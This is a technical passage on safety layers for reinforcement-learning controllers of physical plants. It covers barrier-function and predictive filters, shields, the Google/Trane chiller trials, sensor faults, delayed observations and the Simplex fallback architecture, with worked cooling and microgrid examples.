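The linear filter lets the aisle go all the way to its limit in one step. A control barrier function (CBF) slows the approach as the limit gets nearer. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit, such as h = 27 − T for an aisle at temperature T. In its usual form, with the simplest choice of braking rule, the filter allows an action a only if

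$$\nabla h(s)^{\top}\bigl(m(s)+b(s)\,a\bigr)\ \ge\ -\kappa\,h(s)$$

Here m(s) is how the plant would change without any action, and b(s) is the effect of the action. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes, so the margin may shrink by at most a fraction κ per minute.

In the same aisle, each point cut from the fan speed adds 0.008 °C a minute, and the margin is 0.5 °C. With κ = 0.1, the aisle may warm by 0.05 °C a minute. If the temperature would otherwise hold steady, the filter therefore allows a cut of 6.25 points. Five minutes later the aisle is at 26.75 °C and the allowed cut has halved to about 3.1 points. The operator sees the temperature approach the limit gradually instead of jumping to it.

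With a larger κ, the filter intervenes later. With κ = 0.2 it allows a first cut of 12.5 points, the same as the linear filter. With κ = 0.4 it allows all 20 points, and five minutes later the aisle is at 27.3 °C. The theory assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but this one acts every five minutes. In a model this simple, κ multiplied by the interval between corrections must not exceed 1.

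*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a filter needs a model in which the action enters linearly, as above, which keeps the calculation fast. If the model is inexact, the designer can add a disturbance with a known bound. Finding h is the hardest part, because in every state the filter is meant to protect, the plant must have at least one action that satisfies the condition. A plain temperature margin often fails this test.

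Suppose the aisle is at 26.9 °C when a surge in server load warms it by 0.05 °C a minute, even with the fans at full speed. With κ = 0.1, the condition permits only 0.01 °C a minute, so no action qualifies. A valid h would have to account for the reserve cooling capacity so that the filter acts earlier. Without one, the designer must specify what the filter does in this case. For example, it could run the fans at full speed and accept the smallest possible breach of the condition, or hand the plant to a fallback controller.

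### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter checks that the plant can still recover after the proposed action. It searches for a whole sequence of actions whose first member is as close as possible to the proposal:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}}\lVert a_0-a\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{l+1}=f(s_l,a_l),\quad s_l\in S_{\text{safe}},\quad s_L\in M$$

The sequence must stay within the actuators' limits, keep every predicted state s<sub>l</sub> safe, and end in the terminal set M, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. Like MPC, the filter executes only the first action and then repeats the search. But MPC looks for the sequence that performs best on a control objective, while the filter looks for the one closest to a policy's proposal.

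Suppose the fans can speed up by only 5 points per step, and the aisle warms by 0.04 °C per step for each point the fans are below their original speed. The linear filter allows a cut of 12.5 points, which takes the aisle to 27 °C. In the next step the fans are still 7.5 points short, which adds 0.3 °C, and in the step after that they are 2.5 points short, which adds 0.1 °C. The aisle ends at 27.4 °C although the model was correct at every step.

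A predictive filter includes the recovery in its plan. It allows a cut of 8.75 points, then raises the speed to 3.75 points below the original for one step, and then restores it fully. The two shortfalls add up to 12.5 points, so the aisle just reaches 27 °C.

If the search finds no safe sequence at a later step, the filter continues with the last one it found. That sequence ends in the terminal set, so it is safe as long as the plant behaves as predicted. Suppose an unexpected load brings the aisle to 26.95 °C after the first step instead of 26.85 °C. The stored sequence still adds 0.15 °C, so the aisle ends at 27.1 °C. A robust version plans for the largest disturbance from the start, so here it would have made a smaller first cut.

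This kind of filter is demanding because it needs a model of how the plant moves over many steps, bounds on the disturbances, and a terminal set with a controller that works inside it. A plant owner who has all this might reasonably ask why not use MPC without RL. The best reason to add RL is that the filter's model only has to be accurate, or cautious, about the quantities that have limits. It can ignore energy use, wear and prices, which the learned policy handles. If the same model would also predict those well, the case for adding RL is much weaker.

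### What the learner learns from a corrected action

When a filter reduces a proposed 20-point cut to 12.5 points, the learner can credit the result to either the proposed or the executed action, as with a shield. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value estimate on the executed action, because otherwise it credits results to actions that were never carried out. Krasowski and colleagues consider this a better fit for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from any recorded action. On-policy algorithms learn from the current policy's own choices, so they may do better with the proposed action.

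Crediting rewards to proposed actions has the same drawback as with shields. Cuts of 15, 20 and 30 points all lead to the same result, so nothing discourages the larger ones. A learner that records executed actions has no data on cuts above 12.5 points and must extrapolate the value of a 20-point cut. It can overestimate that value, as offline RL does, and the filter prevents it from collecting the data that would correct the error.

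With a filter, the penalty for an unsafe proposal can grow with the size of the correction, here 7.5 points. Engineers can also train the policy in a simulator without the filter and add the filter only at deployment, but then the policy may never have learned to stay within the limits and may need frequent correction.

Projection also distorts exploration. It moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe set, so the learner gathers a disproportionate amount of data there and little from the interior. For much of the learning period, the plant therefore operates at a safety limit, where model errors do the most harm.

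Krasowski and colleagues compared projection with two alternatives on two small simulated tasks with reliable safety checks, a pendulum and a quadrotor. Replacement substitutes a random safe action or a fail-safe controller's action, even if it is far from the one the policy proposed. Masking offers the policy only safe actions, as a pre-shield does. All three methods kept the systems safe. Replacement is the crudest but performed best on average across five RL algorithms, and penalising corrections improved performance further. Krasowski and colleagues also found 47 studies with hard guarantees, of which six concerned power systems, all tested in simulators.

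### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

Engineers often assume that a filter must limit how good the policy can become. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Their result requires a perfect filter φ, with two properties in every state from which the plant can still stay safe:

$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{for every }a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{for every }a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

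The filter always outputs a safe action and leaves actions that are already safe unchanged. Any policy is therefore safe when it acts through the filter, and safe policies are unaffected, so the best result achievable with the filter is the best result of any safe policy. A standard RL algorithm that would converge on an ordinary problem also converges on the filtered one, because the filter is part of the plant that the algorithm learns to control.

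Crediting the outcome to the action the policy proposed is therefore valid as long as the filter stays the same. The policy may well rely on the filter, which Oh and colleagues accept because their method deploys the policy with the filter used in training. If an operator switches the filter off for maintenance, or an engineer updates its model, the guarantee no longer covers the combined system.

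A filter that is too strict also loses the guarantee. If it assumes 0.06 °C per point when the true value is 0.04, the controller can never learn to use the safe cuts between 8.3 and 12.5 points. The theorem also covers performance only after learning has converged, so on the first day a perfect filter ensures safety but not low energy use or steady behaviour. Oh and colleagues note that in earlier studies policies repeatedly proposed the same unsafe action, which made the corrected action oscillate. An operator would find such a plant hard to understand even if every setpoint were safe.

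In practice, nobody has a perfect filter for a large system. Oh and colleagues say that the exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Their test tasks, with a simulated car, had more than 40 observed quantities, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. One version used the network's output directly to determine whether an action was safe. It still allowed some violations, though fewer than unfiltered RL or constrained policy optimisation. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could come to rest safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its final policies matched or outperformed the unfiltered ones.

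That second filter works because a stationary car is safe. A server room has no comparable resting state, so a cooling plant would need a different terminal set, perhaps the states in which the existing controller runs with spare capacity.

### A remote microgrid

Filters have been applied to detailed infrastructure models, though this evidence also comes mostly from simulation. Su and colleagues cite a projection method for distribution grids with a guaranteed 100% safety rate, but warn that constraints satisfied in theory may be violated in a real grid because the simulation model differs from it.

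In *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026) simulated a village power supply with one wind turbine, one battery and two fuel generators. Their units check and correct actions during operation, including the continuous battery power, so despite their name they work more like filters than precomputed shields.

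The rules are typical of real equipment. A generator needs three minutes to warm up and five to cool down, must run for at least 30 minutes once started, and may not average more than 70% of its rated power over 48 hours. The battery should stay between 10 and 90% charge. Above all, supply must match demand every minute. Writing one filter for all these rules is difficult, so Nekoei and colleagues used a hierarchy. One unit handles each device, another coordinates the two generators, and the top unit balances the whole microgrid. Each unit has its own digital twin, a simulation that it updates with sensor readings, and enforces only the rules for its own part.

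The RL controller decides only whether to start a generator, stop one or change nothing, and how fast to charge or discharge the battery. The units work out the rest. Most checks are simple limits, but the top unit also runs a predictive check. Before accepting a command, it simulates nine minutes in which it tries to start the generators from the second minute on. It runs this simulation once with demand rising and wind falling at their fastest historical rates and emergency reserves allowed, and once with demand and wind constant and no emergency reserves. If supply falls short in either case, it changes "stop" to "no change", or "no change" to "start".

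A simplified calculation with constant demand and wind power shows what this prevents. Suppose demand is 400 kW, wind supplies 100 kW and the only running generator supplies 300 kW. After a stop command, the generator delivers nothing while it cools down for five minutes, then 100 kW while it warms up for three. The battery must supply the missing 25 + 10 = 35 kWh. With 5% losses, this takes 5.5% of its 672 kWh capacity, so the battery must start above 15.5% to stay above 10%, the lower limit of its normal range. At 14%, the unit blocks the stop.

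The controller trained for 100,000 simulated minutes, or about 69 days, using a year of measured demand and wind. Nekoei and colleagues then tested it on 100 days spread over ten months. It used 24% less fuel than a set of rules currently used in industry, caused similar battery wear and violated no constraints. Random commands sent through the same units became acceptable but remained inefficient.

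A comparison with a penalty method is more informative about filtering itself. Nekoei and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of the same algorithm, with penalties for shortages and generator overloads. It also ended up avoiding shortages, but burned more fuel than the filtered version. A version with a fixed penalty for shortages and no predictive check also burned more fuel and sometimes left the village short of power.

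Penalising the controller whenever the predictive check intervened also made it worse, although Krasowski and colleagues found the opposite on their small tasks. The penalised controller kept generators running longer to avoid corrections, and a running generator burns 10 litres an hour even at zero output. This seems a reasonable explanation for the different results. A penalty helps when the controller can stay far from the safety boundary without losing much performance, but this microgrid saves fuel by operating close to it.

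The safety guarantee assumes accurate digital twins, and in these tests the twins were exact because each one copied the true state of its device at every step. The absence of violations confirms the logic of the units, but it is little evidence that they would keep a microgrid safe if a charge sensor drifted or a generator failed to start. The training episodes also came from the same year of data as the tests. The predictive check usefully allows for uncertain wind and demand, but only for changes no faster than those already on record.

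### Operating a transmission grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) applies a simpler check to simulated transmission grids. The controller's actions are discrete (it can disconnect a power line or do nothing), but the check works like a one-step filter. It simulates the next step and blocks any action that would load a line above 98% of its thermal limit, leaving the grid unchanged. In the layered version, a high-level policy picks from a small set of grid changes, and a change is carried out only if it passes the check.

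An episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if the grid collapses. In the table, a peak loading of 1.00 means the most heavily used line reached its thermal limit.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal operation | RL alone | 164 | 0.92 | – |
| | Random actions with safety check | 102 | 0.96 | – |
| | RL with safety check | 188 | 0.89 | – |
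| Small grid, line outage | RL alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | RL with safety check | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Layered RL with safety check | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | RL alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Safety check only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Layered RL without check | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Layered RL with safety check | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage, the safety check more than tripled the survival time of ordinary RL, but it did not enforce the limit. Peak loading still averaged 1.14, although Malik describes safety as a hard invariant. This is probably because "do nothing" is a poor fallback once a line has failed. If the remaining lines are already overloaded, vetoing every bad action leaves them overloaded, and a one-step forecast cannot identify a solution that takes several steps. The layered version avoided the problem mainly by proposing better actions, since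 the check intervened only once in four episodes.

On the large grid, the advantage almost disappears. RL alone survived every episode with a peak loading of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full combination. The layered policy without the check came closest to the limit. These results fit poorly with Malik's conclusion that ordinary RL is insufficient for grid control.

The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains a drafting note about missing charts. It describes the "safety check only" controller as a random policy in one place and a trained one in another, and it gives two different accounts of what replaces a vetoed action. The outage result is interesting enough to repeat, but it comes from 20 simulated episodes on a small test grid.

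## What a safety layer depends on: correct limits, models and sensors

Every proof for a shield or filter assumes that the limits are correct and compatible, the model covers the plant's real behaviour, the sensors give the true state in time, and the equipment carries out its commands. If one of these assumptions is false, a safety layer can work as designed and still fail to protect the plant. The fullest account of how this happens comes from the Google and Trane cooling trials, where Luo and colleagues had to correct limits, data and models while their controller ran real chiller plants.

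### The trials at two sites

The first plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the second served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learned controller and the existing controller took alternate days for three months, so both ran in similar weather and under similar patterns of use. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller still affected the plant. They compared energy use only between hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

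This comparison produced the savings of 9% and 13% mentioned earlier. The learned controller also kept measured quantities within their limits about as often as the incumbent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 9% saving to the campus and describes the evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Engineers had tuned the incumbent beforehand, so the test was stricter than a comparison with an average plant.

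Savings were largest in cool weather at low load, and smallest when the machines ran near capacity. At one site the cumulative saving rose as the trial went on. More data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may all have contributed, but their effects cannot be separated in this trial. The three-month average at that site is higher than the saving in the first weeks.

### How the controller filtered its actions

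Every five minutes the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of setpoints and machine states. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, predicted the energy use and the limited measurements over the next 15 minutes. For a measurement c with an upper limit u, the filter kept only the actions in the set

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a:\ \mu_c(s,a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a)\le u\}$$

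Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the average of the ten predictions of the highest value c will reach, σ<sub>c</sub> is their standard deviation, and α was 1. Suppose chilled water may not exceed 7.2 °C. An action with an average prediction of 6.9 °C passes if the standard deviation is 0.2 °C, because the sum is 7.1 °C, but fails if the standard deviation is 0.4 °C, because the sum is 7.3 °C.

From the remaining actions, the controller usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus one standard deviation. On 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day, it explored by subtracting the standard deviation instead, which favours actions whose energy use is uncertain but might be low. It then chose at random, with better-scoring actions more likely to be picked. Exploratory actions had to pass the same filter.

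The standard deviation measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how wrong they are. Ten networks trained on the same log can all make the same error. Even if the standard deviation described the errors perfectly and they followed a normal distribution, an action at the filter's boundary would break the limit about 16% of the time. The warmer, cheaper setpoints tend to lie near that boundary. Luo and colleagues could accept some risk because the site allowed small violations of the limits on measurements.

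### Writing the limits down

The controller had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measurements. Software can check a constraint on an action, such as a setpoint's allowed range, before sending the command. Checking a constraint on a measurement beforehand requires predicting how the plant will respond.

Facility managers could look at a particular situation and say whether something was wrong, but nobody had ever asked them to list all such situations in advance. Some of the limits were complicated. One, on a temperature t<sub>1</sub>, had the form

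$$t_1\le\min\Bigl(h_3,\ 3+\max\bigl(h_1,\ \min\bigl(l_1,\ l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\bigr)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where the other symbols are measurements or values chosen by the manager. A formula like this can describe a limit that tightens in hot weather. Suppose o<sub>1</sub> is the outdoor temperature, l<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are 15 and 35 °C, l<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>1</sub> are 10 and 6 °C, and h<sub>3</sub> is 12 °C. The limit on the water is then 11 °C when it is 25 °C outside and 9 °C when it is 35 °C outside. If someone enters l<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>1</sub> the wrong way round, the limit becomes 12 °C in all weather, which is three degrees too warm on the hottest days. The filter would enforce the wrong limit faithfully, and its log would show no violations.

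Luo and colleagues instead describe rules that were too strict. Several times they found the incumbent controller taking actions that the new rules prohibited for the learned controller. Some limits on measurements were so tight that both controllers broke them. The team spent a lot of time working with Trane to relax these limits.

Engineers can find some of these errors before commissioning by applying the new limits to the incumbent's log. Each breach points either to a limit that is too tight or to a problem nobody had noticed. But this check can't reveal a limit that is too loose. If the incumbent always kept the water at 7 °C, a mistaken upper limit of 12 °C would pass.

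### When no action satisfies every limit

On some steps the filter in the cooling trials rejected every candidate. Each rule looked reasonable alone, but some combinations were impossible to satisfy.

Suppose two chillers are running and each needs at least 40 litres of water per second. Three pumps together deliver 105 litres per second, which is enough until one fails and the other two can deliver only 70. Stopping a chiller would solve the problem, but to prevent wear, another rule forbids stopping a chiller within two hours of starting it. If both chillers started recently, no action satisfies all the rules for up to two hours, and someone has to decide which rule to break.

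When this happened in the trials, control went back to the incumbent, which could keep running because nobody had programmed the new rules into it. Luo and colleagues then found the conflicting constraints and corrected them with Trane.

Uncertainty can also make the filter reject every action. With a limit of 7.2 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the average prediction must be 6.7 °C or lower. If the coldest water the plant can make at that load is predicted to be 6.8 °C, the filter rejects everything, although the plant would probably stay within its limit. Returning control is the right response, but an owner should expect it to happen more often in the first days, when the networks have seen little data on the effects of different actions.

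A shield computed in advance reveals conflicts between rules before the plant starts, provided that the model includes the pump failure, whereas a filter that searches for actions during operation reveals them only when the conditions that cause them occur. Georgescu and colleagues point out that assumptions buried in the model make it hard to diagnose why a set of rules cannot be met. The cause is easier to find if engineers have written the assumptions down separately.

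### A model that ignores the controls

A model that underestimates an action's effect, as in the earlier fan-speed example, misplaces the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. If the networks predict a temperature without using the proposed action at all, μ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>c</sub> are the same for all 100,000 candidates. The filter then cannot separate safe actions from unsafe ones, so it accepts all of them or none. The standard deviation does not reveal this error, because all ten networks can learn the same shortcut.

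Luo and colleagues' early models had this fault because the incumbent controller had hardly varied many of its actions, and the fault didn't show up in the average prediction error.

The team also tested the models by changing one action in a recorded moment and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. For example, at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling), running two chillers takes more energy than running one, while at 800 tons it takes less. They collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

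To improve the score, the team cut the measurements from 176 to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. They accepted a sometimes higher ordinary prediction error in return for a model that responded to its actions. The model still could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. Although the incumbent had produced about ten times as much data, the team eventually trained the model only on data from days when the learned controller was in charge, and there are no such data on the first day.

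The model also predicted only 15 minutes ahead. That was long enough for most setpoints, but not for stopping a chiller, which the plant may need again before the rules allow a restart. The team therefore used hand-written rules instead of the model to choose the number of chillers.

Model coverage remains a problem even with a simulator. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses a trial on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, two heat stores and two units that generate both heat and electricity. The RL controller trained in a detailed simulator that engineers had calibrated with measurements from the plant. Over two days of validation data, the simulated totals were within 6% of the measured ones for electricity and 5% for gas. However, several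 calibrated parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements.

| | Rules, 90 simulated days | RL, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | RL, 3 real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply temperature below target | 1.1 °C | 0.9 °C | 1.1 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

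The RL controller did better than the rules on cost, efficiency and temperature shortfall in simulation, but worse on all three in the factory. The factory runs were short and started from different conditions, so the cost and efficiency differences may mean little. The RL controller's temperature shortfall was about three times that of the rules, which is harder to dismiss.

The factory's safety layer was not designed to prevent such a shortfall. During production, it returned control to the rules if the temperature in the middle of the buffer store left the range of 45 to 85 °C. The supply target was 70 °C, measured at the top of the store. Water could therefore be much too cool for the production processes without breaching the safety limit.

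### Sensors that drift, stick or use the wrong units

When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the shared supply pipe should give nearly the same temperature. At the cooling sites they sometimes didn't, and the gap jumped when somebody recalibrated the chiller sensors.

In one case the chiller's sensor read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the pipe's. The limit was 45 °F in the pipe, but a chiller setpoint of 45 °F produced a pipe reading of 43 °F. The controller learned to request 47 °F, which saved energy and still met the limit. Luo and colleagues reasonably count this as an improvement. But if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same request would produce 47 °F in the pipe, which is above the limit, and the model would need new data before its predictions were accurate again.

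The controller's correction also depended on the pipe sensor being right. If that sensor was the faulty one and read 2 °F too low, the water was actually at 47 °F when the limit appeared to be met. The learner can't detect this error from the two readings, which show only the difference between the sensors. Any other safety layer that uses the same pipe sensor can't detect it either.

The team also found missing readings, sudden jumps, impossible values and sensors stuck at one number. A sensor stuck at 44 °F will satisfy a 45 °F limit however warm the water becomes. Some sensors used different units from the limits, so a reading of 10 °C (50 °F) would easily pass a 45 °F limit if the two numbers were compared directly. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation, but engineers found others only by watching the controller closely or investigating why it had lost control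 of the plant.

Ali and colleagues put five checks between each hotel reading and their temperature forecaster, which learns every five minutes. The checks include rejecting missing values, restricting temperatures to a physical range and capping how far one reading can change the model. During a replay of hotel data, three isolated temperature errors of 3.3 to 5.1 °C left no lasting offset, and the forecasts settled within nine cycles. These checks suit sudden faults, but they can miss a sensor that drifts by a tenth of a degree a month, because its readings stay within the physical range and each looks normal beside the last.

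### Late and incomplete readings

Even an accurate reading may arrive late or describe only part of the plant. A shield then has to track every state the plant could be in. If B<sub>t</sub> is the set of possible states at step t and a<sub>t</sub> is the action taken, the next set is

$$B_{t+1}=\{s'\ \text{consistent with the new reading}:\ s'\in\mathrm{Next}(s,a_t)\ \text{for some } s\in B_t\}$$

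The shield may allow only actions that are safe in every state in the set. It must also avoid situations in which the possible states require different actions, because no single action would be safe in all of them.

In the water tank described earlier, an open valve can raise the level by up to 2 litres per step, and the shield lets it stay open at 98 litres or less. If the reading is one step old and the valve has been open since, the tank may hold 2 litres more than the reading shows, so the threshold falls to 96 litres. With a delay of three steps, it falls to 92, and the controller loses 6 litres of usable capacity even if the level never rises that fast.

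Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, measured how much this caution reduced performance in a simulated grid world. A robot collected treasures while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions even though it received the child's position late. The figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
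|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

A three-step delay cut the robot's score by 37% and increased interventions by 34%. About half of the drop in score came with the first step. These percentages won't transfer to a cooling plant, where temperatures change much more slowly than a child's position, but delay should still reduce performance and increase interventions.

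In a driving simulator, longer delays made the shield brake earlier. It also switched on and off several times in one approach, because the dangerous behaviour it guarded against often didn't occur. The car never broke the safety rule, but a passenger would find the shield's interventions hard to anticipate. In the pedestrian test, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay.

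The guarantee holds only up to the longest delay the designer allowed for. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a measure called controllability, the longest delay under which a given state still counts as safe. An engineer could use it to decide how old a reading may be before another controller should take over. Old readings can also be a problem in ordinary plants. Luo and colleagues' software filled short gaps in the data with earlier readings, and if the last valid temperature is 15 minutes old, a filter that treats it as current is working three steps late.

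The same reasoning applies to incomplete readings. Each of the Darmstadt heat stores has three temperature sensors, but the water between them forms layers at different temperatures, so the readings don't show exactly how much heat is stored. Lademann and colleagues note that most industrial plants have fewer sensors than the Darmstadt plant.

Past readings can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the tank's gauge shows only bands of 10 litres, and the reading has just moved from "80 to 89" to "90 to 99" with the valve open. The level rises by at most 2 litres per step, so it must now be 90 or 91. The shield can safely keep the valve open for four more steps, after which the level could be anywhere from 90 to 99 litres and the valve has to close. Without the history, the shield would have to treat the level as 99 litres and close the valve at once.

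*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields of this kind on six simulated tasks. One learning algorithm broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with one. Giving the learner the list of possible states but no shield did not keep it safe, because it still had to try dangerous actions to learn that they were dangerous.

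As with other shields, the guarantee depends on a complete model. If the tank develops a leak that the model omits, the true level may fall outside the set of levels the shield tracks, and the shield can then no longer guarantee safety. Carr and colleagues also warn that a shield designed only to avoid bad states can end up blocking every action. They prevent this by requiring that the goal stay reachable, as shields for liveness properties do.

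### Commands that the equipment does not carry out

A filter predicts the effect of the action it approves, but the equipment may carry out a different one. The building management system at the cooling sites could alter commands, and the thermostat in the Indiana house rounded them. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), another account of the house trial, recommends excluding data from learning when the action taken doesn't match the command. This protects the model, but the unintended action has already affected the plant.

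A limit on the rate of change can also fail when commands are lost. Suppose a cooling valve is at 20% and may move by at most 10 percentage points per step. The controller requests 30%, 40% and 50%, but a network fault blocks all three commands. If the software measures each change from the previous request, it will permit 60% when the connection returns, and the valve will jump by 40 points. Ali and colleagues measure the change from the last executed command, whoever issued it, so their limit would permit only 30%.

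Status displays can also be wrong. In Ali and colleagues' system, 78 of 104 units once reported that the learned controller was active although the software was sending them no command. Tests caught the mismatch before production. In a live building, an operator might have credited the learned controller with the old controller's results.

Engineers can read back the executed setting, as with the thermostat in the house trial. They can also include the local control loops in the model, but Lademann and colleagues report that manufacturers often don't disclose how those loops work.

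### Correcting limits and models during operation

Engineers and algorithms can correct limits, models and sensor data as a plant runs, and the cooling trials support relying on such corrections for later weeks. The team relaxed bad limits, repaired data and trained better models, and the controller saved energy despite its early faults. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also became less restrictive and earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

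On the first day there is little data for correcting a safety layer's assumptions, and a robust shield is at its most restrictive. Georgescu and colleagues' system repairs a false assumption only after the plant's behaviour has contradicted it, so the old rules still apply the first time this happens. A condition that arises on one day in a hundred has a 1% chance of arising on the first day and a 26% chance of arising in the first thirty, so a false assumption about it will most likely still be uncorrected after a month.

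Limits that are too tight are also much easier to discover than limits that are too loose. Engineers investigate a tight limit because it blocks actions, wastes energy or returns control to the incumbent controller, but they notice a loose one only when the plant gets close to real harm. Corrections made during operation therefore tend to loosen the limits, which improves performance but does less for safety. Engineers could counter this by starting with narrow limits and widening them one at a time, though savings would be smaller in the first weeks.

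Experience from one site can, however, improve the first day at another. Luo and colleagues made a checklist of the data faults they found at their first site, which made the same inspection much quicker at the second. The limits were harder to reuse, since each site needed its own list of sensors, actions and constraints.

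## Switching to a conventional controller

When the filter in the Google and Trane trials rejected every action, the plant's existing controller took over. A switching scheme uses this handover as its main safeguard. It takes control away from the learned controller for minutes or hours instead of correcting single actions. It works with any policy, because engineers need to trust only the fallback controller and the monitor that decides when to switch.

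### The Simplex architecture

The best-known scheme of this kind, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to upgrade industrial software while it runs. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. With Simplex, new software can run the plant while simpler, trusted software is ready to take over. Sha and his colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. They invited the audience to put bugs in its control software and reported that the bugs could not degrade its performance.

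*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check tests the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. A chiller command is harder to check because its quality may become clear only hours later. But the monitor only has to establish that the plant will still be in a state the fallback controller can handle, not that the command is good.

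Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the older laws can handle.

The monitor and the fallback controller must also keep working when the policy fails. In a plant, this is a reason to run them in the building management system and not on the server that runs the policy, because a monitor on that server would freeze if the server did. Runtime assurance is the usual aerospace term for the wider family of such designs.

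### When the monitor has to switch

Suppose a server room must not exceed 27 °C. Only one chiller is running, so the room can warm by up to 0.1 °C a minute. The fallback controller cools the room by starting a second chiller, which takes eight minutes to deliver cold water. The monitor checks the plant every five minutes.

If the fallback controller takes over at temperature T, the room can warm by another 0.8 °C, so the takeover must happen at 26.2 °C or below. But a monitor that leaves the learned controller in charge cannot step in for another five minutes, during which the room may warm by 0.5 °C. It can therefore leave the learned controller in charge only while

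$$T+w(\Delta+d)\le T_{\max}$$

where w is the fastest possible warming, Δ is the control interval and d is the chiller's start-up time. Here the threshold is 27 − 0.1 × (5 + 8) = 25.7 °C.

The general rule uses a recoverable set R, which contains no unsafe states and which the plant never leaves under the fallback controller. If β(s) is the fallback controller's action in state s, and Next(s,a) is again the set of possible next states, then

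$$\mathrm{Next}(s,\beta(s))\subseteq R\ \text{ for every } s\in R$$

and the monitor accepts the learned controller's action a only if Next(s,a) lies in R. If the plant starts in R, it stays there. The monitor has checked every learned action that goes ahead, and the fallback controller's actions keep the plant in R by definition.

The recoverable set is usually smaller than a shield's winning region, because it includes only the states from which this particular fallback controller keeps the plant safe. But engineers can find it without searching through every possible strategy.

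*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways to check the condition. The monitor can apply a fixed margin, simulate the proposed action for one step, or compute every state that might follow it. The 25.7 °C threshold is a fixed margin, which is simple but ignores the proposed action. At 25.9 °C, it would trigger a switch even if the learned controller proposed to start the second chiller itself, an action that would keep the room at or below 26.7 °C.

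The same threshold can also be too lax. Suppose both chillers are running, and a chiller must stay off for 15 minutes after a stop. If the learned controller stops one, that chiller can't supply cold water again for at least 23 minutes, and the room could warm by 2.3 °C in that time. The stop is therefore safe only at 24.7 °C or below. At 25.5 °C, the fixed threshold would permit it, and the room could reach 27.8 °C. Such details differ between plants, so the switching rule needs a new design for each use case, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out.

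### Switching too late or too early

The natural rule of switching when the learned controller is about to break a limit is unsafe, because cooling may then arrive too late. Suppose the room is at 26.4 °C at 10:00 and the monitor forecasts 26.9 °C for 10:05, which is within the limit, so it leaves the learned controller running. At 10:05 it forecasts 27.4 °C and switches, but the second chiller delivers no cold water until 10:13, when the room has already reached 27.7 °C.

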